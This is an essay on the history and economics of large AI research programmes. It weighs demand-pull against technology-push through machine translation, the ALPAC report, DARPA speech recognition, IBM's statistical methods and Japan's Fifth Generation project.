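# Demand-pull and technology-push in the building of large, costly AI systems for hard problems

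## What the two explanations claim and how a case can test them

Since the 1950s, governments and companies have occasionally paid for artificial intelligence (AI) systems far larger and more expensive than the programs in ordinary use at the time. There are two competing explanations for this spending. The demand-pull explanation is that people build a large, costly system because cheaper methods have failed to solve an important problem and somebody wants it solved badly enough to pay. The technology-push explanation is that people build the system because a new technique or a new generation of hardware has become available, and they look for uses afterwards.

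The terms demand-pull and technology-push come from economists who study innovation, and who have debated the two explanations in cases such as railways, oil refineries and corn syrup. Demand-pull is the view that the size and value of a need, as expressed by those who will pay, determine what people invent. Technology-push is the view that new knowledge, techniques or hardware determine what people invent, and that they find uses for it later. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, point out that either view in its pure form assumes innovation follows a straight line between science and the customer. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, reject that assumption because real innovation is uncertain and somewhat disorderly.

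If market demand produces the inventions that are needed, a government has less reason to pay for basic research. Officials have therefore taken sides, including within DARPA, the US military's research agency, in the 1980s.

### Patents and railway investment

The classic evidence for demand-pull comes from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who sorted American patents by industry and compared them with each industry's spending. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) compares about 90,000 railway patents with the railways' investment in track and equipment and with their share prices, which Schmookler used as a measure of expected profit. The three series rise and fall together for about a century. Share prices reached their highest point in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

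That is equally consistent with technology-push, since inventors may have produced waves of new equipment that the railways then spent money to install. Schmookler tested this in several ways. Patents generally turned up or down one to three years after investment did, and since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, invention and investment roughly coincided. If each wave of invention had caused the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, but it peaked around 1910. To check whether only major inventions mattered, he used a chronology of about 250 of them and settled doubtful dates in favour of the inventions coming first. Even then, they showed no consistent lead. Growth in the railways' output and workforce, however, generally peaked and bottomed out one to seven years before investment. Schmookler concluded that demand for railway service changed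 first and investment followed, with invention moving at about the same time as investment.

He was less sure why invention should move with investment, and allowed that both might be responding to the same outside conditions. He found an argument about profit persuasive. An improvement costs roughly the same to invent however well the product sells, but the return grows with sales. Suppose a better brake would win its maker an extra one per cent of the market. In a market worth $10 million a year, that is $100,000 of sales. In a market worth $2 million, it is $20,000, which may not cover the cost of inventing the brake. An inventor with several half-finished ideas will work hardest on the one that improves a product customers are buying.

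Schmookler also asked how often a scientific discovery had prompted an invention. His assistants compiled lists of roughly 1,000 important inventions in railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining, and found a direct scientific stimulus in only one or two cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the inventions had no recorded stimulus of any kind. He thought of science as a reference book that inventors consult when they need it, and in that role it may still be indispensable.

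He also limited the claim in other ways. The railway pattern held only after pioneering inventions had established the industry. This limit matters for AI because several of the costly systems were the first of their kind. He suspected that in papermaking, major inventions might drive investment. In farming, patents fell after the mid-1910s while spending on machinery rose gradually.

His later work compared industries with one another. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reports that investment in up to 23 industries explained 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in the number of patents on equipment for those industries. Scherer repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries and got 54 per cent. When he sorted the patents by the industry that produced them, sales alone explained 24 per cent of the variation, and sales together with the type of technology (electronics,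 organic chemistry and so on) explained 81 per cent. In these figures, demand is still a cause of invention, but whatever the science of the day made easy also has a large effect. Later estimates differ even on the role of demand. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, found support for push but not for pull in American manufacturing between 1977 and 2012.

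### Wants, demand curves and hindsight

By the 1970s, another kind of study had made demand-pull nearly the accepted view. Researchers collected innovations that firms had brought to market, asked what had prompted each one, and counted the answers. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their conclusions invalid. The studies they criticized were of individual firms, so their critique applies less directly to Schmookler, who measured demand by the money an industry had actually spent.

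Mowery and Rosenberg objected mainly to the word "demand", which demand-pull researchers had stretched to cover many kinds of influence. People want so many things that one can find a want behind any successful product. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg found this confusion in every demand-pull study they examined, and proposed a stricter test: an innovation counts as demand-pull only if it follows a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, which is the quantity buyers would take at each price. Under this test, a need becomes demand only when a buyer will pay to have it met, as when a ministry that wants Russian translated by machine offers a fixed sum per page.

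Myers and Marquis's study of successful innovations shows how much the result can depend on what counts as demand. Recognizing a technical opportunity was the main factor in 21 per cent of their cases, market factors in 45 per cent and manufacturing in 30 per cent. They classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand, a total they could reach only by counting the manufacturing cases as demand.

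The studies also suffered from hindsight, because the researchers mostly began with innovations that had reached the market and worked backwards to a cause. Once a product has sold well, it is easy to see that customers wanted it. AcaWiki's summary of *The influence of market demand upon innovation* lists this among the faults that Mowery and Rosenberg found, under the name "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome being explained. It also lists a tendency to study how products spread rather than how people invented them. The British project SAPPHO did better than most by pairing each success with a failure. But the members of each pair had competed for the same market, and Chidamber and Kon observe that an invention too new to have a market could hardly have entered the sample.

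Such inventions can take decades to pay off. Chidamber and Kon describe Casey's history of high-fructose corn syrup, a common industrial sweetener. Casey followed the records from 1932 to 1972 and traced the syrup to medical studies of cell metabolism by researchers who were not looking for a sweetener. Someone who interviewed the syrup's manufacturers in the year it succeeded commercially would probably have heard about the price of sugar rather than the medical research.

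Teubal and Twiss (1979) raise a fair objection to the strict test in *On User Needs and Need Determination*. They argue that a new kind of product comes before its market, so it has no demand curve to follow and should be treated as a response to some vaguer need. This is true of a good deal of AI; nobody could have bought a ride in a driverless taxi in 1985. But if a vague need is enough, demand-pull can never be wrong, since there is always a vague need. A workable compromise is to require a buyer with a budget, and to accept a research contract or procurement order as demand even where no consumer market exists yet. Most early buyers of large AI systems were governments, which left records of their purchases.

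Neither side clearly won the academic debate. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand and supply are both crucial, and objected only to an exclusive interest in one of them. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* (Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona, 2012) applied statistical mapping to the most influential articles on the question. It described the role of demand as a source of innovation more precisely, and emphasised competences, the abilities inside a firm that let it match a technology to a demand. The paper maps the literature rather than testing a new set of innovations, so it shows what scholars in the field had come to think. Judging how much of a particular programme to credit to demand requires examining that programme.

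### How a stalled method can start a large programme

Neither view explains well why problems with an old method lead people to build something big and new rather than adjust the old method or give up. Two ideas from historians of technology help explain this.

Edward Constant, writing about the origins of the jet engine, coined the term "presumptive anomaly" for a forecast, made before the present technology has visibly failed, that it will fail or that a different one will beat it. In the 1920s and 1930s, aircraft with piston engines and propellers were improving every year, but a few engineers worked out from aerodynamics that aircraft could in principle fly at speeds where propellers would lose their efficiency, and they started work on jets. Both push and pull were involved, since the forecast depended on the science and mattered only because somebody wanted faster aircraft. In computing,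 the equivalent is a calculation that a program which works on small problems will need impossible amounts of time or labour on large ones. Such forecasts may be biased, because the people making them are often also asking for the money.

Thomas Hughes borrowed the military term reverse salient, a stretch of front line that has fallen behind the rest, to describe a component that lags behind and holds back a whole technical system. Edison's early electric supply had working generators and lamps, but its low-voltage direct current could not travel economically much further than a mile or so, and engineers concentrated on that weakness until alternating current overcame it. Effort can concentrate on a reverse salient because the rest of the system is already in place, so whoever removes the obstacle collects the value of the whole system.

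TU Delft's lecture slides *Systems approach* (2010) point out that people may disagree about which component is lagging. When a program fails to understand a sentence, one engineer will blame the computer's speed, another the program's ignorance of the world, and a third the shortage of examples to learn from. Each diagnosis leads to a different expensive machine, so a buyer can be right that a problem deserves money and still pay for the wrong machine.

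### The investment condition

Whether a backer ought to pay depends on a comparison with what the existing method already delivers. In its simplest form the rule is to build the large system if

p·V − C > B

where p is the chance that the system will work, V the value of a solution, C the cost of the attempt, and B the net value that the simpler method already yields. The backer spends C whether or not the attempt succeeds. Rearranged, the rule gives the lowest chance of success at which building makes sense:

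p > (B + C) / V

Suppose a solution is worth 1,000, the attempt costs 150 and the simpler method yields 200 (in, say, millions of dollars). The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 350/1,000, or 0.35. If the simpler method yields nothing on this problem, the required chance falls to 150/1,000, or 0.15. A project that was too risky while the simpler method worked may therefore be worth trying once that method fails.

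Schmookler reasoned about railways in much the same way. If a railway is buying equipment anyway, a new design only has to cost less overall than other new equipment. Otherwise, its total cost has to be lower than the running costs of the machines the railway already owns, which is a far harder test.

According to the demand-pull view, programmes begin when a solution becomes more valuable to somebody (V) or the existing method stops producing results (B), whereas according to the technology-push view, they begin when a new technique makes success more likely (p) or new hardware makes the attempt cheaper (C). V has to be the value to whoever is paying, because that is what explains the payer's decisions. For example, a cure for a disease of the very poor may be worth an enormous amount to the world but very little to any company.

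So far the arithmetic supports the idea that failure leads to large systems. One complication is that the rule assumes a backer who builds the new system gives up the old method. Often a backer can keep the old method as a fallback, and then B is lost only if the new system succeeds and replaces it. The condition becomes p > C / (V − B), and with the same numbers the threshold is 150/800, or about 0.19. When the old method fails, the threshold falls only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.15. The failure of a simpler method should therefore matter most where a backer has to choose between the two, for instance because they would share one budget or one team.

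The more serious complication is that failure should also lower p, because a problem on which every cheap method has failed may be harder than anyone thought. Suppose a backer puts the chance of success at 0.30. With B at 200, the bar is 0.35 and the backer declines. The simpler method then fails, and the bar drops to 0.15. If the backer takes the failure as a modest warning and lowers p to 0.20, the project goes ahead. If the backer takes it as a sign that nobody knows how to solve the problem and lowers p to 0.10, the backer still declines. In this example, a failure improves the case for building only if it lowers p by less than 0.20, which is B divided by V.

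Both reactions are reasonable, and the formula favours neither. Which one is right depends on what people learned from the failure. If a method ran out of computer memory, p for a bigger machine stays roughly the same, whereas a method that produced nonsense for reasons nobody understood lowers it. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether the failure of simpler methods attracts money or drives it away.

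### Three questions for each case

Eight cases, running from machine translation in 1954 to the general AI models of 2026, give a chance to see which way it went. Three questions apply to all of them:

- Did the money follow the failure of simpler methods?
- Did it produce a working system?
- Was that system the kind its backers had predicted?

The answer to the question about money depends largely on dates. Demand-pull requires that a simpler method fell short, then a buyer with a budget appeared, and then the programme began. Technology-push fits better if the backers committed themselves while the simpler method was still doing well, or straight after a new chip or technique appeared and before anyone had a use in mind. A forecast that the simpler method would fail can replace an observed failure if someone wrote it down before the backers committed money. Dates don't prove a cause, as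 Schmookler saw when he could not tell whether investment drove invention or both responded to the same conditions, so a contract or proposal in which the backers gave their reasons is stronger evidence than the order of events.

Why a system was built and whether it worked are separate questions. A system works if, outside a demonstration, it does the job its buyer paid for. A government may urgently need a system and pay generously for it, yet face a problem that no technique of the day can solve. Demand would then explain only the spending, which would count against the view that need determines what people invent.

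Backers' predictions tend to describe both the problem and the kind of machine that will solve it, and they can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose a ministry pays for a machine that reasons from hand-written rules, the machine disappoints, and ten years later a statistical program from another laboratory solves the problem. Demand explains why people were working on the problem, while the supply of techniques explains which kind of solution they ended up with. The prediction has to come from a document written before the result, to avoid the hindsight that spoiled the studies of the 1970s.

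### The problems that attracted no money

A history of large programmes is biased towards problems that attracted funding, however carefully it dates events. A funded programme leaves contracts, reports, machines and often a public row. Historians seldom write about hard problems that attracted no money, and those problems leave almost nothing behind.

Suppose simpler methods fail on 100 important problems, and backers start large programmes on only 5 of them. Investment has then followed failure in 5% of cases. A historian who studies only the large programmes will miss this and conclude that failure leads to investment, because simpler methods had failed before all five. Chidamber and Kon describe a similar bias inside companies. Managers who have to cut a research budget first drop the projects least likely to make a quick profit, so the projects left for researchers to study tend to be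 for products with a ready market. Chidamber and Kon also have doubts about a British study that drew its sample from winners of the Queen's Awards, because firms had to nominate their own innovations and those with no profit to show had little reason to apply.

Eight funded cases can still refute universal claims. One instance of backers paying before the simpler method had failed is enough to refute the claim that money always follows failure, and one expensive programme that produced no solution refutes the claim that enough money always produces one. The eight cases cannot supply a rate, because the denominator would have to include unfunded problems. Machine translation and speech recognition fill a little of this gap. American funders pulled back from both while the problems were still unsolved, so each history includes some years when many people needed a solution and very few were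 willing to pay for one.

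## Machine translation and speech recognition after their funding was cut

Machine translation and speech recognition both had willing buyers in the American government. Intelligence agencies wanted Soviet documents in English, and DARPA wanted a computer that could understand people talking at a normal pace. In each case the researchers fell short, or seemed to, and the sponsor then spent less. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee whose report ended most American funding for machine translation. Three years after the report, he wrote a letter that led his own laboratory to stop its work on speech recognition.

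### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English versions almost immediately. The story made the front page of the New York Times. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), the program had only six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, with at most two English equivalents for each. The rules mostly chose between the two equivalents or swapped the order of neighbouring words. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program picked one by checking the ending that followed.

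Paul Garvin, the Georgetown University linguist who devised the rules, worked with sentences that suited them. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Most concerned organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal." About 20 others dealt with law, politics and general subjects, and the team had written dictionary codes to fit those particular sentences. Journalists quoted mostly from this second group.

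Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, told reporters that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract research funds. In June 1956 the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant with money that came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By then Soviet researchers had built a similar program, and the CIA's director was a good friend of Dostert's. Georgetown assembled more than 20 researchers, who gave up on the 1954 method within months.

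The agencies committed their money after an apparent success. They had a real need for translation, because officials worried about how little they knew of the Soviet Union. But human translators were the simpler method, and there is little sign that they had failed before the agencies started paying for a machine.

### What ALPAC found

In October 1963, the director of the NSF, acting also for the CIA and the Department of Defense, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation. The academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects.

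The committee could study a machine translation system in daily use at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. Since February 1964, the division had been translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by computer, with human editors correcting the output. The committee compared the system's costs with those of three alternatives that used human translators, including the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent work to part-time translators with specialist knowledge.

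| Source of the translation | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force's own translators | $40 (Russian words) |
| Air Force computer with human editing | $36 (Russian words) |
| Air Force's outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) |
| JPRS | $16 (English words) |

The $36 understates the computer's cost because it leaves out overheads and the price of the equipment, whereas the contractors' and JPRS's prices include overheads. JPRS was slightly more expensive than it appears, since an English translation usually has more words than its Russian original, but it was still clearly the cheapest. It was also faster, guaranteeing 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force system.

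Most of the Air Force's cost and delay came after the computer had finished translating. Correcting the English accounted for 31 per cent of the cost, and retyping and assembling the document for another 40 per cent. Georgetown's researchers had done no better when they tried to produce useful translations in 1962. Their corrected output took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

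Uncorrected machine translations were hard to read. The American Institutes for Research tested readers on the same Russian documents in different translations. In physics, people reading raw computer output were 21 per cent slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 per cent in physics but only to 23 per cent in the earth sciences. In a sample article on space biology, the Air Force program produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues. The Russian words can mean either, and the program could not detect that the article was about biology.

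ALPAC also found a surplus of translators, not the shortage that people had offered as a reason for building the machines. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service's Washington office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee wrote to 45 information offices, mostly in government, that had complained of a lack of translators, and 25 replied. Nine confirmed the problem, but seven of them blamed a lack of authorised posts. Only one office said it could not find qualified people.

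### Whether ALPAC rejected the technology or the demand

The committee rejected both the argument that the technology was ready and the argument that there was demand for it, though it was more careful about the technology. It thought useful machine translation was very unlikely to arrive soon, but admitted that nobody could rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but thought nobody could say when. The committee said its attitude might have been different "if there were some pressing need for machine translation, but we find none."

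In terms of the investment condition, ALPAC found that the existing method worked well (a high B), that a solution would save little money (a low V) and that success was some way off (a low p). The small saving was a good reason to stop only because the chance of success was also small. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so a machine that halved this bill would have saved $6.5 million a year and repaid the whole $20 million of research in about three years. Halving the bill was plausible, since only about $5 of JPRS's $16 went on editing, typing and overheads.

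The committee's way of measuring demand also had a weakness. A government scheme paid for translations abroad with foreign currency earned from surplus crops, and it received requests for five times what it could supply. ALPAC dismissed this because the demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That was reasonable for a committee deciding how to buy translations in 1966, but demand depends on price, and a machine was attractive because it might eventually translate for almost nothing. ALPAC's figures show only that few people wanted more translation at human prices, which leaves open how much they would want at a price near zero. ALPAC had a partial answer for its intelligence customers, having heard that analysts were already too busy to use more material, however cheap it was.

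One of ALPAC's observations supports the technology-push explanation. The committee had met no intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translation, yet several agencies proposed to spend more on machine translation. They were apparently more interested in the technology than in the translations. They may have hoped to skim large amounts of text that wasn't worth paying a translator for, but ALPAC found nobody with a budget for that purpose.

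Pierce wanted some of the research to continue. After the committee had finished, he recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. The academy published his statement with the report because people feared that the report, read alone, would end support for linguistics as well. The fear had some basis, since most funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996).

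Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the ALPAC report came out, counted only a few American institutions with translation projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, argues that people exaggerate ALPAC's effect, since work also continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. Most of the money for finding a better method disappeared, but the Air Force never stopped using computers for translation. In 1970 it adopted Systran, a rule-based program by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project.

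### Pierce's letter and DARPA's speech programme

Speech recognition had started with small tasks. In the 1950s, researchers at Bell Laboratories built systems that recognised single spoken digits. By the late 1960s, programs could recognise perhaps 100 words if the speaker paused between them. They could not follow ordinary speech, in which words run together.

Pierce argued in 1969 that the methods then in use would never achieve general speech recognition. He made the argument in a letter to the journal of the Acoustical Society of America, which Furui (2015) summarises in a paper with the same title, *Whither Speech Recognition?*. According to Pierce, people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would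 need a machine with a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He called the existing research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid knowledge. Bell Laboratories stopped its own work and resumed it a few years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

At DARPA, by contrast, Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. This is closer to demand-pull than anything in the history of machine translation, because a buyer paid for a more ambitious method after the simple one had clearly reached its limit. But the programme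 was also a bet on a new technique, because many AI researchers believed that a program could make up for unclear sounds if it knew about grammar and the subject of conversation.

Roberts wanted a system that would understand anyone using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, persuaded him to accept a more modest target and put it in writing. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar on a single task, with less than 10 per cent semantic error. A semantic error is a sentence whose meaning the program gets wrong. Mishearing "the" as "a" doesn't count if the program still does what the speaker asked.

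### How Harpy recognised a sentence

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built several systems for the programme and used each one to improve the next. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and checked guesses about what the speaker had said. The graduate student James Baker built Dragon, which used statistics instead. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) treated speech as the output of a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that nobody can observe directly, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. Dragon searched for the chain that best explained the recording. It correctly identified 83 per cent of 578 test words, whereas Hearsay-I had a word error rate of 45 per cent on a test of the same size. But Dragon ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I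 because it examined every possible path through the states.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy demonstrated in September 1976, combined the two. Before recognition began, a program compiled the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciations into a single network, in which every path from start to finish was one way of pronouncing one allowed sentence. Speakers change their sounds where words meet, so "did you" often comes out as "dijoo". Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that the program applied rules for these changes while generating the network, so Harpy did not have to apply them again for every sentence.

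Recognition then meant finding the path that best matched the recording. The number of paths grows quickly with sentence length. If ten words can follow each word, there are a million possible six-word sentences. At each step, Harpy kept only the best path so far and those that scored nearly as well, a technique now called beam search. It can lose the correct sentence if the opening words score badly, but it saves a great deal of computing.

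Reddy reports that Harpy had a semantic error rate of 5 per cent on a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, and responded ten times faster than the target required. Hearsay-II, the more flexible successor to Hearsay-I, made 16 per cent semantic errors with the same grammar. These are the developers' own figures, and Harpy was less accurate in harder conditions. When it recognised strings of digits from 20 speakers, half of them new to it, its error rate rose from 2 per cent to 7 per cent, and to as much as 11 per cent over the telephone.

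DARPA nevertheless ended the programme in 1976 without the planned second phase. The National Research Council attributes this to a dispute over testing. Nobody had settled at the start how to measure the results, and some researchers, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the programme had missed its objectives. Harpy's design probably made the dispute worse. It could recognise only sentences that were already in its network. Reddy accepted that the network needed a lot of memory and would be hard to extend beyond 10,000 words, although he believed his group could get round these limits. Roberts had originally wanted a 10,000-word system, so Harpy could meet the written target and still fall far short of what DARPA had set out to buy.

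### IBM's statistical method

IBM kept paying for speech research after DARPA stopped. It already had a group under Frederick Jelinek that treated speech recognition as a problem in probability when James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the same approach, joined the company in 1975. The group counted how often each word followed the two before it in large collections of text, instead of asking linguists to write down which sentences were grammatical. It also used recordings to adjust the program's model of pronunciation automatically. A statistical model can improve by processing more examples, without needing an expert to find and correct its mistakes, as hand-written rules do.

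The method was extremely slow at first. The National Research Council reports that the Bakers' program, with its 1,000-word vocabulary, took about an hour to decode one sentence on an IBM mainframe. If the sentence lasted three or four seconds, the program was about 1,000 times too slow for conversation. This was a much less worrying failure than the ones ALPAC described, because computers were getting faster at a fairly steady rate. At a doubling every two years, a thousandfold improvement takes 20 years, whereas nobody could estimate when a rule-based program would stop confusing cells with cages.

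In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others from the speech group applied the same reasoning to translation. They supposed that a French sentence, f, had started life as an English sentence, e, which someone had garbled in transmission. The program's job was to recover the most probable English original. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from evidence back to causes,

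P(e|f) ∝ P(e)·P(f|e)

where P(e|f) is the probability that e is the right translation of f, P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English at all, and P(f|e) is the probability that e would turn into f. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The full formula also divides by P(f), which is the same for every candidate and does not affect the choice.

Take the French sentence "J'ai froid", which is literally "I have cold". Suppose the program considers two translations, with these made-up probabilities:

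| English candidate | P(e) | P(f\|e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have cold | 0.2 in a million | 0.4 | 0.08 in a million |
| I am cold | 20 in a million | 0.1 | 2 in a million |

"I have cold" matches the French word for word, so its P(f|e) is four times as high as that of "I am cold". But English speakers hardly ever write "I have cold", so the overall score for "I am cold" is 25 times as high. The program doesn't need a rule about how French people describe being cold.

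P(e) can be estimated from English text alone, which is plentiful. For P(f|e), the group needed the same text in both languages, so it used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which Canada publishes in English and French. The program began by treating every French word in a sentence as equally likely to match every word in the corresponding English sentence. If "la maison" is paired with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", "la" and "the" appear together both times, so the program raises the probability of that match. "Maison" then becomes more likely to match "house", because "the" is already matched with "la". Repeating this over a very large number of sentences produces a probabilistic dictionary without a linguist having to write it.

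IBM's researchers had a method that worked for speech, came across a suitable collection of text, and tried the method on it. This part of the history is technology-push, because they had not set out to fix the problems ALPAC had complained about.

### From statistical translation to the transformer

Statistical programs dominated translation research by the early 2000s, and Google built its free online service on them. In 2016 Google began replacing that system with a neural network, a program that sets a very large number of adjustable values by training on examples. The network read the whole source sentence, then produced the translation one word at a time instead of stitching together phrases from a table. When people compared the two systems in Google's own tests on fairly simple sentences, the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors.

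The reverse salient in these networks was their word-by-word processing. They could not start on the tenth word of a sentence until they had finished the ninth. The chips that ran them were best at doing thousands of calculations at once, so much of the chips' capacity went unused during training. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a design called the transformer. A transformer processes all the words of a source sentence together and calculates how much each should influence the others. For example, to translate "The lamp fell off the desk and it broke" into French, a program has to connect "it" with "lamp" to choose the feminine pronoun. The transformer learns to give "lamp" a large weight when processing "it", however many words separate them.

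"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) tested the transformer design mainly on English–German and English–French translation. On English–French, the design set a new record for a single model after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Companies later used it for general language models, which learn from all kinds of text and can translate without being built to do so. By 2025 these had largely overtaken specialised translation systems. At that year's Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main public evaluation each year, human judges placed Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the leading group for most of the language pairs they scored. The organisers had picked harder texts because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. Quality was still much lower for languages with little written text to learn from.

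### Who paid for the working systems

Neither original programme delivered what its sponsor wanted. The Air Force got a translation service that needed human editors, and DARPA got a speech recogniser that worked in tests. Later funding, given for other reasons, paid for most of the work that followed.

In speech recognition, IBM hoped to sell dictation machines to offices, and DARPA resumed funding in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing programme. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to bring simpler products to market, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. According to the National Research Council, the company supported itself with custom projects, simple products and, from 1986, a series of DARPA contracts. In late 1993, the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech. They set up a new development team and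 raised money by selling a quarter of the company to Seagate, a maker of disk drives. In July 1997 they released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released a competing program in August. People had wanted to dictate to a machine for decades, but the timing of the product depended on the hardware.

The cancelled DARPA programme deserves some of the credit, since the Bakers developed their method under it. But Harpy, the system that met the programme's target, had discarded Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and probabilities of this kind became central to commercial speech recognition. When DARPA resumed funding, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance and ran them every year. This spread successful techniques quickly, though critics thought it also narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

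In translation, several buyers with different needs replaced the CIA. The European Commission, which had to publish in several languages, adopted Systran in the 1970s. DARPA supported IBM's statistical work in the early 1990s and paid for large programmes in Arabic and Chinese translation after the September 2001 attacks. Google funded neural translation and the transformer with advertising revenue, and offered translations for free because they made more of the web useful to more people. Its users were people who wanted translations if they were free, a demand that ALPAC had set aside.

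Few people predicted what kind of system would succeed. Dostert expected about 100 hand-written rules, and the developers of the 1954 program expected translation to need special-purpose computers. The speech programme's planners emphasised knowledge of grammar and meaning, but the dictation programs of 1997 relied mainly on the statistics of sounds and word sequences. Those programs were also evidence against Pierce's view, because they took useful dictation without anything like a native speaker's understanding. Yngve, however, had warned in 1964 that machines would have to understand a text before they could translate it adequately. Whether language models understand anything is disputed, but the best translation systems of 2025 had learned from writing on almost every subject, which is closer to what Yngve had in mind than any of the programs in between.

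## Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build computers with human intelligence. Two years later DARPA started Strategic Computing, also a ten-year programme, and justified it to Congress largely as a response to Japan. Planners in both countries thought AI needed far more computing power, and both programmes paid for the development of parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors working at the same time. Both programmes produced parallel computers more or less as planned, but neither produced the machine intelligence it was meant to achieve.

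### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's planners counted four earlier generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to chips that held an entire processor. They justified a fifth by citing social needs, such as raising productivity in offices, supporting an ageing population and saving energy. These needs did not amount to demand, because the ministry was paying for research and no customer had ordered a machine.

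Some observers suspected a more practical motive. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation to overcome their language barrier with the West. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) cites a similar argument by J. Marshall Unger, who believed Japan backed the project because Western-designed computers handled Japanese characters badly. If Unger was right, simpler machines had failed at a job every Japanese office needed done. But manufacturers solved that problem during the 1980s with word processors that converted phonetic typing into characters, which required no automated reasoning.

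In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who based its work on logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of the step-by-step instructions used in ordinary languages, and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ken is Aiko's parent, that Aiko is Yuki's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can deduce that Ken is Yuki's grandparent. ICOT measured a machine's speed by how many of these deductions, or inferences, it could make per second, and aimed for 100 million to 1 billion. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, estimated that the logic machines of 1983 managed about 10,000, so ICOT needed an improvement of at least 10,000 times.

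Most of the improvement had to come from parallel processing, which was hard to combine with logic programming. When a Prolog program follows one rule to a dead end, it backs up and tries another. Keeping track of abandoned branches across hundreds of processors is difficult, so ICOT's own language, KL1, dropped automatic backtracking and committed a program to each rule it chose. This made parallel machines practical, but programmers had to write the search for an answer themselves, and automatic search had been much of the appeal of logic programming.

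The Japanese government spent more than ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project, roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. By 1992 ICOT had several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds above 100 million inferences a second, at the bottom of its target range. Its researchers had written experimental programs for legal reasoning, circuit layout, protein analysis and the board game Go.

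Hardly anyone outside the project adopted the machines. A company would have had to rewrite its software in KL1 to use one, and ICOT had no application valuable enough to justify the trouble. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations and personal computers ran existing programs and got faster every year. In 1992 MITI offered ICOT's software free to anyone, then funded two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary computers.

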